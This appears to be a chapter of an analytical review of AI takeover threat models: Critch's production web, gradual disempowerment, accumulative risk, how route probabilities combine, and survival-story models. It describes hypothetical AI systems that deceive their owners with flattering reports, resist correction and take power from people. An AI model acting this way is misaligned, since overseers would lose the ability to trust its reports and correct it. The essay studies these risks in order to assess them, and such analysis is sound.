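Andrew Critch, another AI researcher, puts competition at the centre of his account. His 2021 post *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* describes processes that continue whichever agents carry out the steps. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the rest keep going and that person catches up, whoever is in front.

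He then tells a story about a similar process in the economy:

1. Companies buy AI software that advises managers, and the managers find that it can do nearly all of their work.
2. Companies that don't automate their decisions fall behind.
3. Highly automated companies in materials, property, construction and utilities negotiate so quickly that they trade more and more with one another. Together they can make almost anything without outside help. Critch calls this network the production web.
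4. Within a few years, most of them have replaced all their workers, with generous retirement packages.
5. People get a wealth of cheap goods. Regulators can't follow the transactions, and antitrust law, which asks whether consumers are worse off, gives them nothing to act on.
6. Everyone eventually realises that the companies' goals are incompatible with human survival. By then the factories are well defended and people depend on them. Farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which the machines can do without, gradually run out.

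Critch varies the details to show that they don't matter much. In one version, software replaces the engineers before the managers. In another, banks automate themselves to keep up with the companies, and governments demand detailed reports. Some countries then relax their rules to attract the companies, and their economies boom. Stricter countries follow or become less significant. Some people call for a shutdown, but governments can't carry one out without a civil war against the companies and everyone who depends on them.

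Critch concludes that aligning or closing one company would change little, because a competitor would take its place. He compares competition to a control loop that pushes production to speed up again whenever something slows it down. He therefore wants to reduce the pressure to compete and also give AI systems better goals.

The variations show that the story doesn't depend on who automates first. They show less about whether anything could stop it, since Critch wrote all three versions to end the same way. The version with stricter countries is the most informative because it at least describes an attempt at resistance and why it fails.

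### Would aligned companies end up there?

In the comments under the post, Christiano and another AI researcher, Vanessa Kosoy, objected that the systems in the story are simply misaligned with their owners. Christiano agreed that competition forces companies to produce and invest a great deal, but argued that shareholders could still spend the proceeds on whatever they liked. He also asked why an AI manager that could secure electricity for its factories wouldn't put the same effort into securing food and oxygen for the people it worked for.

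Critch replied that alignment is a matter of degree. He imagines a board of directors that meets regularly with its automated chief executive to correct the system's decisions. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the system to act without them. Even if the system warns that its decisions will match the directors' wishes less closely, they tell it to go ahead. Every board wishes the others would stop doing this, but they never reach an agreement. Critch regards this as a failure to bargain, and thinks extra researchers would do more good by working on cooperation than on alignment.

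Christiano answered that a system that keeps its owners content while drifting away from what they want is a central example of misalignment. Another commenter suggested that Christiano and the person he was answering disagreed about how hard it would be to check the system. If a small team could do it in a couple of days, a board that skips the check has made a commercial choice, but if checking takes almost as much effort as training, the system was never very trustworthy.

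They also disagreed about how much it costs a company to care about people. Christiano supposed that the world on average saves and reinvests 99% of its income while you save 95%. By the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold, he said, your share would have fallen by about half. In a simple model where wealth grows in proportion to the savings rate, the fall is smaller:

10,000^(0.95 ÷ 0.99) ≈ 6,900

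You would be 6,900 times as rich, and your share of the world would have fallen by only 31%. Christiano added that taxes already move much more than this from people who save a lot to people who save little. So feeding and housing people wouldn't ruin a company.

But this calculation covers only the money spent on people, whereas Critch's board loses time to supervision. If a supervised company needs a week to agree a deal and its competitors need a minute, it could lose most of its business. Christiano's answer works only if the company's owners can trust its AI system without supervision. The dispute therefore depends largely on how good alignment becomes. Boards lose little by ending supervision if alignment is excellent, but competition gives them a reason to end it too early if alignment is only good enough for the systems to sell.

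Carl Shulman made a different objection, that a handful of governments could force a slowdown if their AI advisers were honest. He pointed out that the United States, its NATO allies and Japan together produced over $40 trillion a year, and China over $14 trillion. These powers regulate companies and invade small countries for reasons much less serious than human extinction. Honest advisers would tell their leaders that everyone, including the leaders, was going to die. Shulman thought reasonably effective alignment would remove most of the risk.

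Critch still saw at least a 10% chance that two or more cultures would give up control step by step this century until humanity died out, compared with about a 3% chance of a takeover by a single power. In 2024 he gave a 50% chance that humanity would gradually hand the Earth to AI in a way that led to extinction.

Shulman's point is strongest against Critch's version of the story, because governments usually act when their own members are about to suffocate. It is weaker if people lose their influence while healthy and well paid, because their leaders would then have much less reason to risk slowing down.

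### Institutions that no longer need people

*Gradual Disempowerment*, by Kulveit, Douglas and their co-authors, focuses on this more comfortable kind of loss. It argues that economies, cultures and states serve people reasonably well partly because people influence them deliberately, for example by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and partly because these institutions need people to do the work and so can't neglect them entirely. The paper argues that we underrate the second reason because we have never seen a society that could run without human workers.

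A café sells you coffee because you can pay, and you can pay mostly because somebody needs your work. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy, and about 60% of national income has gone to workers for over a century. If machines did the work, most income would by default no longer go to workers, and companies would have less reason to make what workers want. Past machines replaced people at particular tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved to other tasks. The paper's argument requires AI to replace people at nearly all tasks.

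The change might feel pleasant at first. In a simple model in the paper, wages rise while AI takes over the first tasks, then collapse before it has taken over the last ones. People might also stop training for jobs they expected AI to do soon, and the resulting shortage of workers would make automation more necessary.

States need people for taxes, administration and security. The historian Charles Tilly argued that this dependence helped make states more responsive. A state that needs educated workers and motivated soldiers has reason to build schools and extend rights. Even a dictator needs police officers, who can refuse to shoot. Automated police wouldn't refuse, and they might detect a protest before it started.

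On this view, AI could also make culture less dependent on people, although culture may seem harder to automate. In the past, a harmful ideology could spread, but one that ruined its believers tended to disappear with them. If AI systems could keep producing and spreading an ideology, its survival would no longer depend on how its human followers fared. A small example is "Sydney", a moody and sometimes manipulative character that appeared in Microsoft's chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, later models learned from the posts, and models from other companies can now easily imitate it.

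AI systems could also take over relationships. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, describes a controlled study in which children formed strong bonds within days with robots that couldn't speak. The robots comforted them while their mothers were away. The study shows that people can quickly become attached to machines, but not that this attachment would reduce their influence.

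The paper distinguishes relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people stay rich but have a shrinking say in what happens. The paper compares this to the position of some Indigenous cultures in North America, which produce more elaborate art than ever but have little influence on the states around them. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to get food or energy in an economy that looks prosperous, because AI systems outbid them for land and power or because nobody maintains the supply chains they need.

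### One loop in detail

If the economy stops serving people, voters might get the state to correct it. "Gradual Disempowerment" argues that this may only move the problem, because people would then depend on the state instead of on their employers. The numbers in this example are invented and are in billions of dollars a year, with a flat 30% tax on all income.

| | Before automation | After automation |
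|---|---|---|
| Wages | 600 | 300 |
| Income from capital | 400 | 2,700 |
| Tax revenue | 300 | 900 |
| Share of tax that comes from wages | 60% | 10% |
| Benefits paid to workers | 0 | 400 |
| Workers' income after tax, with benefits | 420 | 610 |
| Share of that income the state could withhold | 0% | 66% |

After automation, workers are 45% richer and the state has more money for everything else, but leverage has shifted from the workers to the state. If all the workers went on strike, the state would lose the tenth of its revenue that comes from wages, whereas before automation it would have lost more than half. The state could now take away two thirds of what the workers live on.

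The companies now provide most of the other 90% of revenue. They can offer to build their next data centre wherever the rules on automation are loosest, so the government has good reason to listen to them. The government may also use their systems to run its ministries and police, so it needs fewer officials who might object. Looser rules lead to more automation and even lower wages, and the cycle repeats from a worse starting point. The companies can also spend part of their profits on persuading voters that these changes are progress.

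Elections are the most obvious place for the loop to break. Workers can still vote, and 610 billion is a lot to defend. Pensioners do little paid work in most democracies, yet politicians rarely dare to cut their pensions. So people can keep some influence after the economy stops depending on their work, at least while the state still depends on their children.

The main evidence in *Gradual Disempowerment* that the loop might continue is the rentier state, which gets its money from a source such as oil instead of taxing its citizens and tends to be less responsive to them. Norway doesn't fit this pattern well, since it has had large oil revenues since the 1970s and is still a democracy. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil, and it needs its citizens to staff its ministries, its army and most of its companies. Oil replaces people only as a source of money, while *Gradual Disempowerment*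 predicts that AI will also replace them as workers, officials and soldiers. Rentier states therefore support the claim that states become less responsive to citizens they depend on less, but they don't show how far this would go with AI.

### Small harms and a final shock

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh proposes an "accumulative" hypothesis, in which AI causes many moderate harms that weaken society until some event triggers an irreversible collapse. She contrasts this with "decisive" accounts, in which one abrupt event causes the damage. Jedlička summarises the harms in her hypothesis as manipulation, threats to digital and biological security, surveillance and loss of trust, economic disruption, and violations of rights.

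Suppose a country could cope with any crisis except the kind that happens once in a thousand years. Its chance of collapse over twenty years would be about 2%. If distrust and cyberattacks weakened it so much that a once-in-fifty-years crisis would make it collapse, the chance would be about 33%. The distrust and the cyberattacks might each look tolerable on their own, and the crisis itself might have nothing to do with AI.

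*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) puts Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis and gradual disempowerment in a single category of unintentional risks involving many agents. But the two accounts need different explanations of why people couldn't recover. In a collapse, AI systems might lose their electricity too, and the survivors could rebuild as they have after other disasters. Gradual disempowerment may involve no collapse at all, so the institutions that exclude people would still be running. Kasirzadeh's account explains well how a disaster becomes more likely, but it needs a further argument that the loss would be permanent.

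### Who is seeking power?

Carlsmith also thinks many competing systems could leave people powerless, but in his argument the systems seek power in ways nobody intended. The accounts in this section rely on that premise to different degrees.

| Account | What takes power from people | Do AI systems have to seek power? | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano's first part | Systems that optimise poor measures | Only later, when they resist reform | People have little say in the future |
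| Critch | Competition to produce more | They gather resources, because companies that do so win | Extinction |
| Kulveit and colleagues | Institutions stop needing people | No | Permanent loss of influence, possibly extinction |
| Kasirzadeh | Harms that weaken society | No | Irreversible collapse |

Critch explains the same behaviour by selection instead of instrumental convergence. He argues that organisations whose only aim is to acquire more tend to outcompete those that also care about something else. This could happen even if no system ever reasoned about power. Thorstad's doubts about what AI systems would choose to pursue don't affect this argument, but Christiano's calculation about saving weakens it by suggesting that the organisations that care about something else would lose ground very slowly.

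Kulveit and colleagues don't assume that AI systems seek power, but their account still includes plenty of power-seeking by people. Companies that build AI lobby against regulation to protect their profits, and governments race for military and economic advantage. These motives are much easier to establish than those of future AI systems because we can already observe them.

Dropping the assumption that the systems are misaligned makes the start of the argument easier to defend and the end harder. Misaligned systems would have a reason to stop people from taking power back. Obedient systems would hand it back if their owners asked, so the argument needs a reason why the owners wouldn't ask, or why asking wouldn't work. Owners might not ask because any company or country that did so alone would lose to its rivals, or because the people who gain from the arrangement don't want to change it.

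A commenter on *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* describes an extreme version of this last possibility. He regards gradual disempowerment as a problem but not an existential threat by itself, because if AI systems still took orders, some human would be in charge, even if it were a billionaire who had killed almost everyone who disagreed with him. Bales doesn't count this case, a dictator with obedient AI systems, as disenfranchisement, but it could still be an existential catastrophe.

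### Would people put up with it?

Jedlička argues that gradual scenarios leave out social conflict. In his view, both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit's group include feedback that makes things worse but ignore feedback that would slow the decline. Society in their scenarios then seems to slide towards disaster without meaningful opposition, which he finds implausible given history.

His examples include the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and the farm workers who destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. He sees early signs of similar resistance in hunger strikes against AI development, attempts to sabotage training data, and the American screenwriters who demanded limits on AI in their 2023 strike. Many of the workers AI threatens are highly skilled and may be better at organising than the Luddites were. People whose livelihoods depend on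 AI companies could form an opposing bloc, and he thinks the two groups could come into open conflict.

He also thinks the expectation of advanced AI could provoke a reaction before the technology arrives. He calls this a social singularity, the point at which the reaction is strong enough to change how people develop or govern AI. Predicting disempowerment could therefore help prevent it. A "global and permanent" loss also seems to require one process to play out the same way everywhere, which he doubts would happen because the European Union, China and the United States have very different institutions.

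*Gradual Disempowerment* considers whether people would notice the process and coordinate to stop it, and whether states, markets and culture would keep one another in check, so the charge that it ignores opposing forces is partly unfair. It argues that economic pressure would spread into politics and culture, and that automated security forces could make protest ineffective. The paper proposes countermeasures, such as taxes on AI revenue, mandatory human oversight and faster democratic processes, but expects that limits on AI influence would mostly buy time. If only a few countries adopted such limits, the most powerful economies might end up being the ones whose people had the least influence.

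There are reasons resistance might fail, but neither side estimates how strong it would be. Suppose people lose 5% of their original influence every year and can reverse the trend as long as they keep at least half of it. If they organise after six years, they have lost 30% and can recover. If they organise after twelve, they have lost 60% and can't. Christiano's worry that there will be no clear moment of recognition suggests a late response, while Jedlička's social singularity suggests an early one.

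Jedlička concedes that machine-breaking often had only a short-lived direct impact, that the authorities might suppress a revolt and so strengthen the existing order, and that the gradual scenario could unfold more or less as described for a long time before unrest interrupted it. He shows that the process is unlikely to be smooth, but it could still end in disempowerment. The British government used soldiers against the Luddites, and those soldiers could at least have refused orders. If Kulveit's group are right about automated security, the best time for people to resist is before governments stop needing soldiers.

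### Could people live off what they own?

Another objection is that people don't need wages if they own the machines. Everyone could hold shares in the whole economy, or the state could tax AI companies and distribute the money. Christiano's calculation suggests that such owners could live very well and lose only a little of their share.

Kulveit and colleagues accept that people might benefit from growth in this way even as they made a smaller share of decisions. They cite Beren Millidge's argument that owning capital doesn't preserve power during rapid growth. Millidge's example is the English landed aristocracy, which was in a strong position when the Industrial Revolution began but lost power to entrepreneurs.

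Suppose the aristocrats' land is worth 100 in an economy whose total wealth is 200. Over the next few generations, the land doubles in value and total wealth grows twentyfold. The aristocrats now own 200 out of 4,000. They are twice as rich, but their share has fallen from 50% to 5%. They would have kept their half if their wealth had been spread across the whole economy, including each new factory. The objection therefore depends on whether people could buy shares in whatever becomes valuable next. A fund that holds every listed company would miss private firms and any AI systems that in effect owned themselves, a possibility the paper mentions.

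In a comment on *Gradual Disempowerment*, Matthew Barnett argues instead that a peaceful decline of humanity could be good from an impartial point of view. He points out that groups often lose relative power as economies grow, and that few people regard the decline of the aristocracy as bad. But the aristocrats' grandchildren had the same rights as everybody else, in a society that still needed people. People in an AI economy would depend on institutions that might have no use for them, so their comfort would be less secure.

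Property is also only as safe as the courts and police that protect it. The economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz have considered a case in which AI systems multiply so quickly that competition makes basic necessities unaffordable, while people become too weak to defend their property rights. And owning something is different from controlling it. The investors Christiano describes did own their shares, but they learned about the world from advisers who deceived them.

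Capital ownership is a good answer to the version of the argument in which people starve. In the flowchart in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, AI replaces workers, who then can't afford basic needs. Income from shares or taxes would let them meet those needs without wages. But many people own almost no capital, so somebody would have to give it to them, preferably while their work still gives them bargaining power. Ownership is a weaker answer to the loss of influence, since the workers in the tax example also had a good income.

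### Would aligned AI warn us?

If AI systems were honest and wanted to help, we could ask them whether we were losing control and what to do about it. Shulman's objection to Critch relies on this kind of advice. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* adds that handing decisions to aligned AI could be good, because people are often selfish and incompetent, and that better decisions might even increase people's effective control over their situation. It also suggests that we might be able to deal with gradual problems as they emerge, whereas by the time an AI takeover or coup is obvious, it may be too late to respond.

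One answer is that companies, ministries and armies will build and use most AI systems, and systems that faithfully serve these organisations will serve the public only as well as the organisations do. A participant in the online debate about the paper imagines an assistant that confirms to its user that they are losing influence and says that only a massive reform of the government would help. The assistant then declines to explain how to bring about such a reform, because the government oversees it and the advice would be illegal.

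Systems described as aligned may also be only probably aligned. An honest system could tell a company that it can build a better successor with a 90% chance of being aligned, and the company might accept because its competitors would. After five such steps, the chance that every system in the chain was aligned would be 0.9^5, or about 59%, even though the company was accurately warned each time.

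Critch's example of the boards illustrates the most general reply. Each director already knows that skipping the meetings is risky, but she has no assurance that the other boards won't skip theirs. A warning gives her more reason to seek an agreement but doesn't create one. Honest AI might help here too, by proposing terms and checking whether everyone kept to them.

Honest advice would prevent most of what happens in Christiano's first story, which depends on systems that make things look better than they are. It would also make Shulman's handful of governments more likely to act in time. It would help least in the tax example, where people might know exactly what was happening and still prefer 610 billion with less influence to 420 billion with more.

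### Removing the steps

The removal test has an unusual result for these accounts, because they don't all start from AI systems that seek power.

| What we remove | What is left |
|---|---|
| AI systems seeking power | Kulveit's and Kasirzadeh's arguments, almost unchanged, and Christiano's with less reason to expect reform to fail |
| Misalignment of individual systems | Kulveit's argument, though it must explain why people don't use helpful AI to regain control, and a disputed version of Critch's |
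| Competition | People hand over only what they want to, and can slow down when they dislike the result |
| AI that can replace people at nearly everything | Institutions still need workers, officials and soldiers, who can refuse to cooperate |
| Losses that reinforce one another | A decline in one area, which the others can help to correct |
| A reason why people can't reverse the change | A long period with little human influence |

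Evidence that AI systems rarely seek power would greatly reduce Carlsmith's estimate, but it would do little to weaken the argument of Kulveit's group. Their argument reaches disempowerment through the claim that people lose their influence once institutions can do without them. Competition explains why institutions would choose to do without them.

The argument is least complete in the last row. According to Sienicki and Sienicki, the transfer of authority to AI, the erosion of human agency and the loss of any realistic way to reverse these changes each need separate support. Competition gives a reason to expect the transfer, and the tax loop plausibly explains the erosion. The main support for the last step is the prediction that automated security and economic dependence would make revolt hopeless, but no country has yet had either to the degree required.

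Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 60% chance that AI can replace people nearly everywhere, a 50% chance that people then lose most of their influence, and a 20% chance that they never get it back. Multiplying these gives a 6% chance of permanent disempowerment. If the loss were certain to be permanent, that chance would be 30%. Without any claim about permanence, 30% is only the chance that people lose most of their influence, which future generations might still regain.

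## How the routes combine into one estimate of risk

Humanity keeps its power only if it avoids every route to disempowerment, so ruling out one route lowers the risk without eliminating it. Someone convinced that no AI system will ever get far enough ahead to rule the world, as Bostrom feared one might, has good reason to worry less about AI. But many systems could still fail together, or people could gradually hand over their influence.

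The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose there is a 30% chance that alignment fails, so that advanced AI systems end up pursuing goals nobody intended. If it fails, there is a 20% chance that a single system takes over, a 15% chance that many systems fail together with permanent results, and a 10% chance that people gradually lose their influence for good. Assume for now that these three outcomes are independent. The chance that none of them happens is then 0.8 × 0.85 × 0.9, or 61.2%, which leaves 38.8% for at least one. The total risk is 30% of 38.8%, or about 11.6%.

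Adding the three probabilities would give 45% instead of 39%, because it double-counts worlds where two routes would have succeeded. The error is small here but grows with the number of routes. Five routes with a probability of 30% each would add up to 150%.

| Route closed | Risk that remains |
|---|---|
| None | 11.6% |
| One system takes over | 7.1% |
| Many systems fail together | 8.4% |
| Gradual loss | 9.6% |

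Taken alone, the single-system route carries a 6% risk (30% of 20%), but ruling it out lowers the total by only about four and a half percentage points, because in some cases another route would have succeeded anyway. Completely refuting Bostrom's argument for this route would lower the estimate of total risk by about two fifths.

### Routes that affect one another

The routes probably aren't independent. If AI systems ran the army and the power grid, a simultaneous failure would be harder to survive, and people would also find it harder to reverse a gradual loss. On the other hand, a world with one dominant system can't also be a world where many equal competitors slowly squeeze people out. The same three probabilities can therefore give very different totals:

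| How the routes are related | All routes open | Single-system route closed |
|---|---|---|
| No two would ever succeed in the same world | 13.5% | 7.5% |
| Independent | 11.6% | 7.1% |
| A less likely route succeeds only where the likelier ones would too | 6% | 4.5% |

A shared cause lies between the last two rows. Suppose governments are equally likely to be competent or incompetent at dealing with AI. If they are competent, all three routes fail. If not, each is twice as likely as before, at 40%, 30% and 20%. The average probability of each route hasn't changed, but the total falls from 11.6% to about 10%, because the disasters now all happen in the cases where governments are incompetent. Making governments competent would remove the whole 10%, which work on a single route could not do.

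Sienicki and Sienicki make a similar point without numbers. They say that blocking an essential step can reduce the risk from one pathway, but that we also need to consider alternative routes and shared vulnerabilities before drawing conclusions about overall risk.

Reducing the risk from one route can also raise the risk from another. If governments kept several AI companies evenly matched so that none could dominate, they might cut the single-system route from 20% to 5%. But the extra competition might raise the chance of gradual loss from 10% to 25%. The total would then be 11.8%, slightly higher than before.

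### If gradual loss doesn't need misalignment

The illustration assumes that things can go wrong only if alignment fails. Kulveit's group, who argue that institutions will stop serving people they no longer need, don't assume this. If the 10% chance of gradual loss applies whether or not alignment fails, the 70% of worlds where alignment succeeds add 7 percentage points, raising the total from 11.6% to 18.6%.

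The gradual route now matters most. Closing it lowers the total by 9 points, to 9.6%, while closing the single-system route still lowers it by only about 4.5 points. Solving alignment completely would have removed all the risk in the first version, but in this one it leaves a 10% risk.

That may be too pessimistic, since honest AI advisers could warn people and help them reach agreements. If aligned AI halved the chance of gradual loss, the total would be about 15%. So people who work on alignment and people who worry about competition disagree partly about how likely gradual loss is if alignment succeeds.

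### Sorting the scenarios

To judge how much the routes overlap, we need to know how they differ. *Distinguishing AI takeover scenarios* (Clarke and Martin, 2021) sorts them mainly by whether AI capabilities jump suddenly, whether one system or many take over, and what goals the systems have. If the goals are bad, it also distinguishes "outer" misalignment, where developers trained the system towards the wrong target, from "inner" misalignment, where the target was fine but the system learned to want something else.

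Applied to the main stories, the questions give roughly these answers:

| Story | Sudden jump? | One or many? | What is wrong with the goals? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom's singleton | Usually | One | Could be outer or inner |
| Kokotajlo's lead in a gradual takeoff | No | One | Could be outer or inner |
| Christiano's simultaneous failure | No | Many | Inner, because the systems learned to seek influence |
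| Christiano's poor measures | No | Many | Outer, because the targets were wrong |
| Critch's production web | No | Many | Disputed |
| Kulveit's gradual disempowerment | No | Many | Perhaps nothing |

Evidence against a sudden jump in capabilities therefore counts mainly against the first row, while evidence that training reliably produces the intended goals counts against most of the rows. In practice, the routes would probably overlap. A revolt by many systems could end with one of them in charge, and companies that had gradually pushed people aside could make a later takeover easier.

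### How researchers divided their concern

One source of probabilities for each route is the judgment of researchers who study the routes. In August 2020, for *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, Clarke, Carlier and Schuett (2021) questioned 135 researchers in AI safety and governance, 75 of whom replied. The survey asked them to assume that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and to say which scenarios were most likely to have led to it.

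In a draft paper on the results, war and misuse of AI together received 26%, and "other" scenarios 25%. That leaves about half for takeover by a superintelligence and the two parts of Christiano's story. Some of the "other" answers were variations on these three. No single route dominated, so refuting any one would have left most of these researchers' concern in place.

The figures are shares of the total risk of a catastrophe, not estimates of how large that risk is. Someone who put the total risk at 10% and divided it in the same way would give the three takeover stories about 5% between them. Clarke and colleagues also warn that the results are only a rough guide and that the scenarios weren't mutually exclusive. For example, a respondent who expected Christiano's two stories to happen one after the other had to decide how to divide a single catastrophe between them.

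The survey also took place more than two years before the release of ChatGPT and covered only people who worked on AI safety or governance. Earlier surveys reached more people, but Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* points out that the least speculative experts may have thought the question stupid and not replied. The earlier surveys asked how likely a catastrophe was, which doesn't tell us how to divide the risk between routes.

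### Does multiplying many premises mislead?

Carlsmith's estimate of about 5% comes from multiplying six probabilities. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks estimates like this often come out far too low, a mistake he calls the multiple-stage fallacy. Jeff Kaufman, a blogger whom Yudkowsky had accused of it, quotes his three complaints in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016):

- People should estimate how likely each stage is if all the earlier ones have happened, but they often fail to do so. Even those who try tend not to change their minds enough, because imagining a surprise is different from seeing one.
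- They overlook other ways to reach the conclusion, so they treat optional stages as necessary.
- They avoid extreme probabilities, so anybody who lists enough stages can make almost anything look unlikely.

Yudkowsky's main example was journalist Nate Silver's list of six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican nomination. Giving each stage a 50% chance puts his overall chance of winning below 2%.

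The first complaint can make a large difference. Suppose that a disaster requires four safeguards to fail. We think there is a 50% chance that AI is very hard to control, in which case each safeguard fails 90% of the time, and a 50% chance that it is easy to control, in which case each fails 10% of the time. Overall, each safeguard has a 50% chance of failing, and multiplying the four chances gives 6.25%. But the true probability is the average of 0.9^4 and 0.1^4, which is about 33%. It is higher because if the first safeguard fails, AI is probably hard to control, which raises the chance that the second fails from 50% to 82%.

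A shared cause therefore raises the probability that every stage of one argument comes true, but lowers the probability that at least one of several routes succeeds.

Kaufman's estimate was about cryonics, the freezing of dead people in the hope of reviving them later. He replied that his probabilities were conditional on the earlier stages, that he had looked for other routes and found none worth counting, and that he had wanted cryonics to work. He conceded that it is really hard to imagine that all the earlier stages have happened, and said this was a reason to take such predictions less seriously. He still thought the method was good because it makes people think through the steps. Businesses use it to predict how many website visitors will buy something, and he says it does much better there than a single guess.

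The comparison with businesses is only partly reassuring, because businesses can check each step against thousands of past customers, and there are no past AI takeovers to check against. *Multiple stages of fallacy* (2023), a LessWrong post, claims that staged estimates of events such as AI takeover are systematically too low. Its author is 75% confident that the post's claims are largely correct.

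Carlsmith avoids the most obvious errors by making his probabilities conditional and by treating their product as a lower bound, because it leaves out some scenarios. It is harder to tell whether he and his reviewers adjusted each probability enough to account for the stages before it.

A shorter argument doesn't solve the problem, because it still depends on the same assumptions. Someone who says only that misaligned AI would probably defeat us is also guessing how many systems would be misaligned, who would resist them and whether anybody would notice in time. Two people who argue this way can't easily find out which assumptions they disagree about. Because Carlsmith's reviewers answered premise by premise, we can see that Thorstad and Kokotajlo disagreed most sharply about whether power-seeking would scale up.

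Listing many routes can make the risk look too high. If we name ten independent ways for AI to disempower humanity and give each a modest 10% chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 65%. A motivated pessimist will be tempted to raise the estimate by splitting one route into three, just as a motivated sceptic will be tempted to lower it by splitting one premise into three.

### Asking what would save us

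Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, start from the opposite end. They argue that AI will destroy humanity if it becomes extremely powerful, unless something prevents this, and they look for what that could be. They find four main possibilities:

- **Technical plateau:** Building such powerful AI turns out to be too difficult. They doubt this partly because millions of AI systems of human ability could be dangerous without any superintelligence.
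- **Cultural plateau:** Humanity bans the research. Accidents might persuade people to do so, but every country and company would be tempted to continue, and the ban would have to last for thousands of years.
- **Alignment:** The systems have no wish to destroy us. They needn't love us, since indifference would be enough. But if an indifferent system flew off into space, its makers would go back to work and build a more useful one.
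- **Oversight:** We reliably detect and disable the dangerous systems. The difficulty is that small risks accumulate. A risk of 0.1% a year, for example, becomes about 63% over a thousand years.

They compare these to layers of Swiss cheese, and humanity is destroyed only if all four layers fail. As with Carlsmith's premises, each layer's probability of failure is conditional on the earlier layers having failed. In their analogy, you are stranded on an island and two companies might each send a boat. To work out your chance of rescue, you need to know how likely the second company is to send a boat if the first one doesn't.

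They calculate the risk for several imaginary people. The middle columns give the chance that each layer works if the earlier ones fail.

| | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Humanity is destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
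| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

The pessimist's estimate of the risk is 6,561 times the strong optimist's, although their estimates for each layer differ by a factor of only nine. Cappelen and colleagues conclude that the risk is probably at least 5%. If you think there is at most an 80% chance that one of the plateaus will save us, you need to be at least 75% confident that alignment or oversight would save us otherwise to keep the risk below 5%.

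Someone who finds the strong optimist's 0.01% and the pessimist's 65.6% equally believable should average them, as in the example of the four safeguards. That gives a risk of about 33%, much higher than the moderate optimist's 6.25%.

This approach avoids the problem of overlapping routes because it doesn't depend on how the disaster would happen. A takeover by one system and a revolt by many both have to get through the same four layers, so refuting Bostrom's argument would lower the estimate only if it gave reason to think one of the layers was more reliable. The drawback is that much of the step from power-seeking to disempowerment is built into the definitions. "Extremely powerful" means powerful enough to threaten humanity's survival, much like "capable" in Dung's argument, and resistance by people is mostly counted as part of oversight.

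### Missing layers

Dung replied that Cappelen and colleagues had left out some ways to survive, such as a world with many superhuman AI systems in which the aligned ones restrain the others. He concluded that their method gives an upper bound on the risk, while arguments from a list of premises may give a lower bound.

They were happy to add this as a fifth survival story, and offered a simple model in which it makes us safer. Suppose each superintelligent system has a 60% chance of being aligned (my figure, for illustration). With only one system, humanity has a 60% chance of surviving. With very many, about 60% are aligned, and if the systems bargain instead of fighting, humanity survives with about 60% of the resources. Most people would prefer that to a 60% chance of getting everything. But they added that the systems might fight, that the misaligned ones might be able to destroy us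 easily anyway, and that the aligned ones might be weaker because making them safe limits their abilities.

They accept that their method gives an upper bound but doubt that it is far too high. They compare it to predicting whether a friend will come to a party by listing the obvious reasons not to, such as illness or a cancelled babysitter, which will cover most cases. But we know those reasons because we have been to many parties, and nobody has seen a civilisation survive powerful AI. If they have missed a fifth layer with a 50% chance of working, including it would halve every figure in the last column of the table.

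Vredenburgh (2025), in *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle*, doubts that the layers are as separate as the model suggests. She draws on the accumulative hypothesis from Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024). If the danger builds up through many smaller harms, AI could stop improving and still destroy us, because people would keep connecting ordinary AI systems to banks, armies and hospitals. Accidents would also be less likely to lead to a ban, since a weakening system can absorb shocks until it reaches a tipping point. For example, banks ran down their reserves for decades before the financial crisis without a failure serious enough to prompt stricter rules.

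Cappelen and colleagues answer that AI able to cause extinction over hundreds of years would count as extremely powerful, so stopping at that level wouldn't be a technical plateau. That keeps the model consistent, but it means a technical plateau must stop AI at a much lower level, so anyone who accepts the definition should consider one less likely.

Dung's suggestion of combining upper and lower bounds works only if both concern the same outcome over the same period. Carlsmith's 5% is the chance that misaligned AI systems permanently disempower nearly everyone by 2070. Cappelen and colleagues consider a few thousand years, and they don't count a world where AI systems hold political control but leave people a good deal of freedom in their personal lives. So a reader can't conclude that the risk lies between Carlsmith's 5% and the alignment fan's 21.6%.
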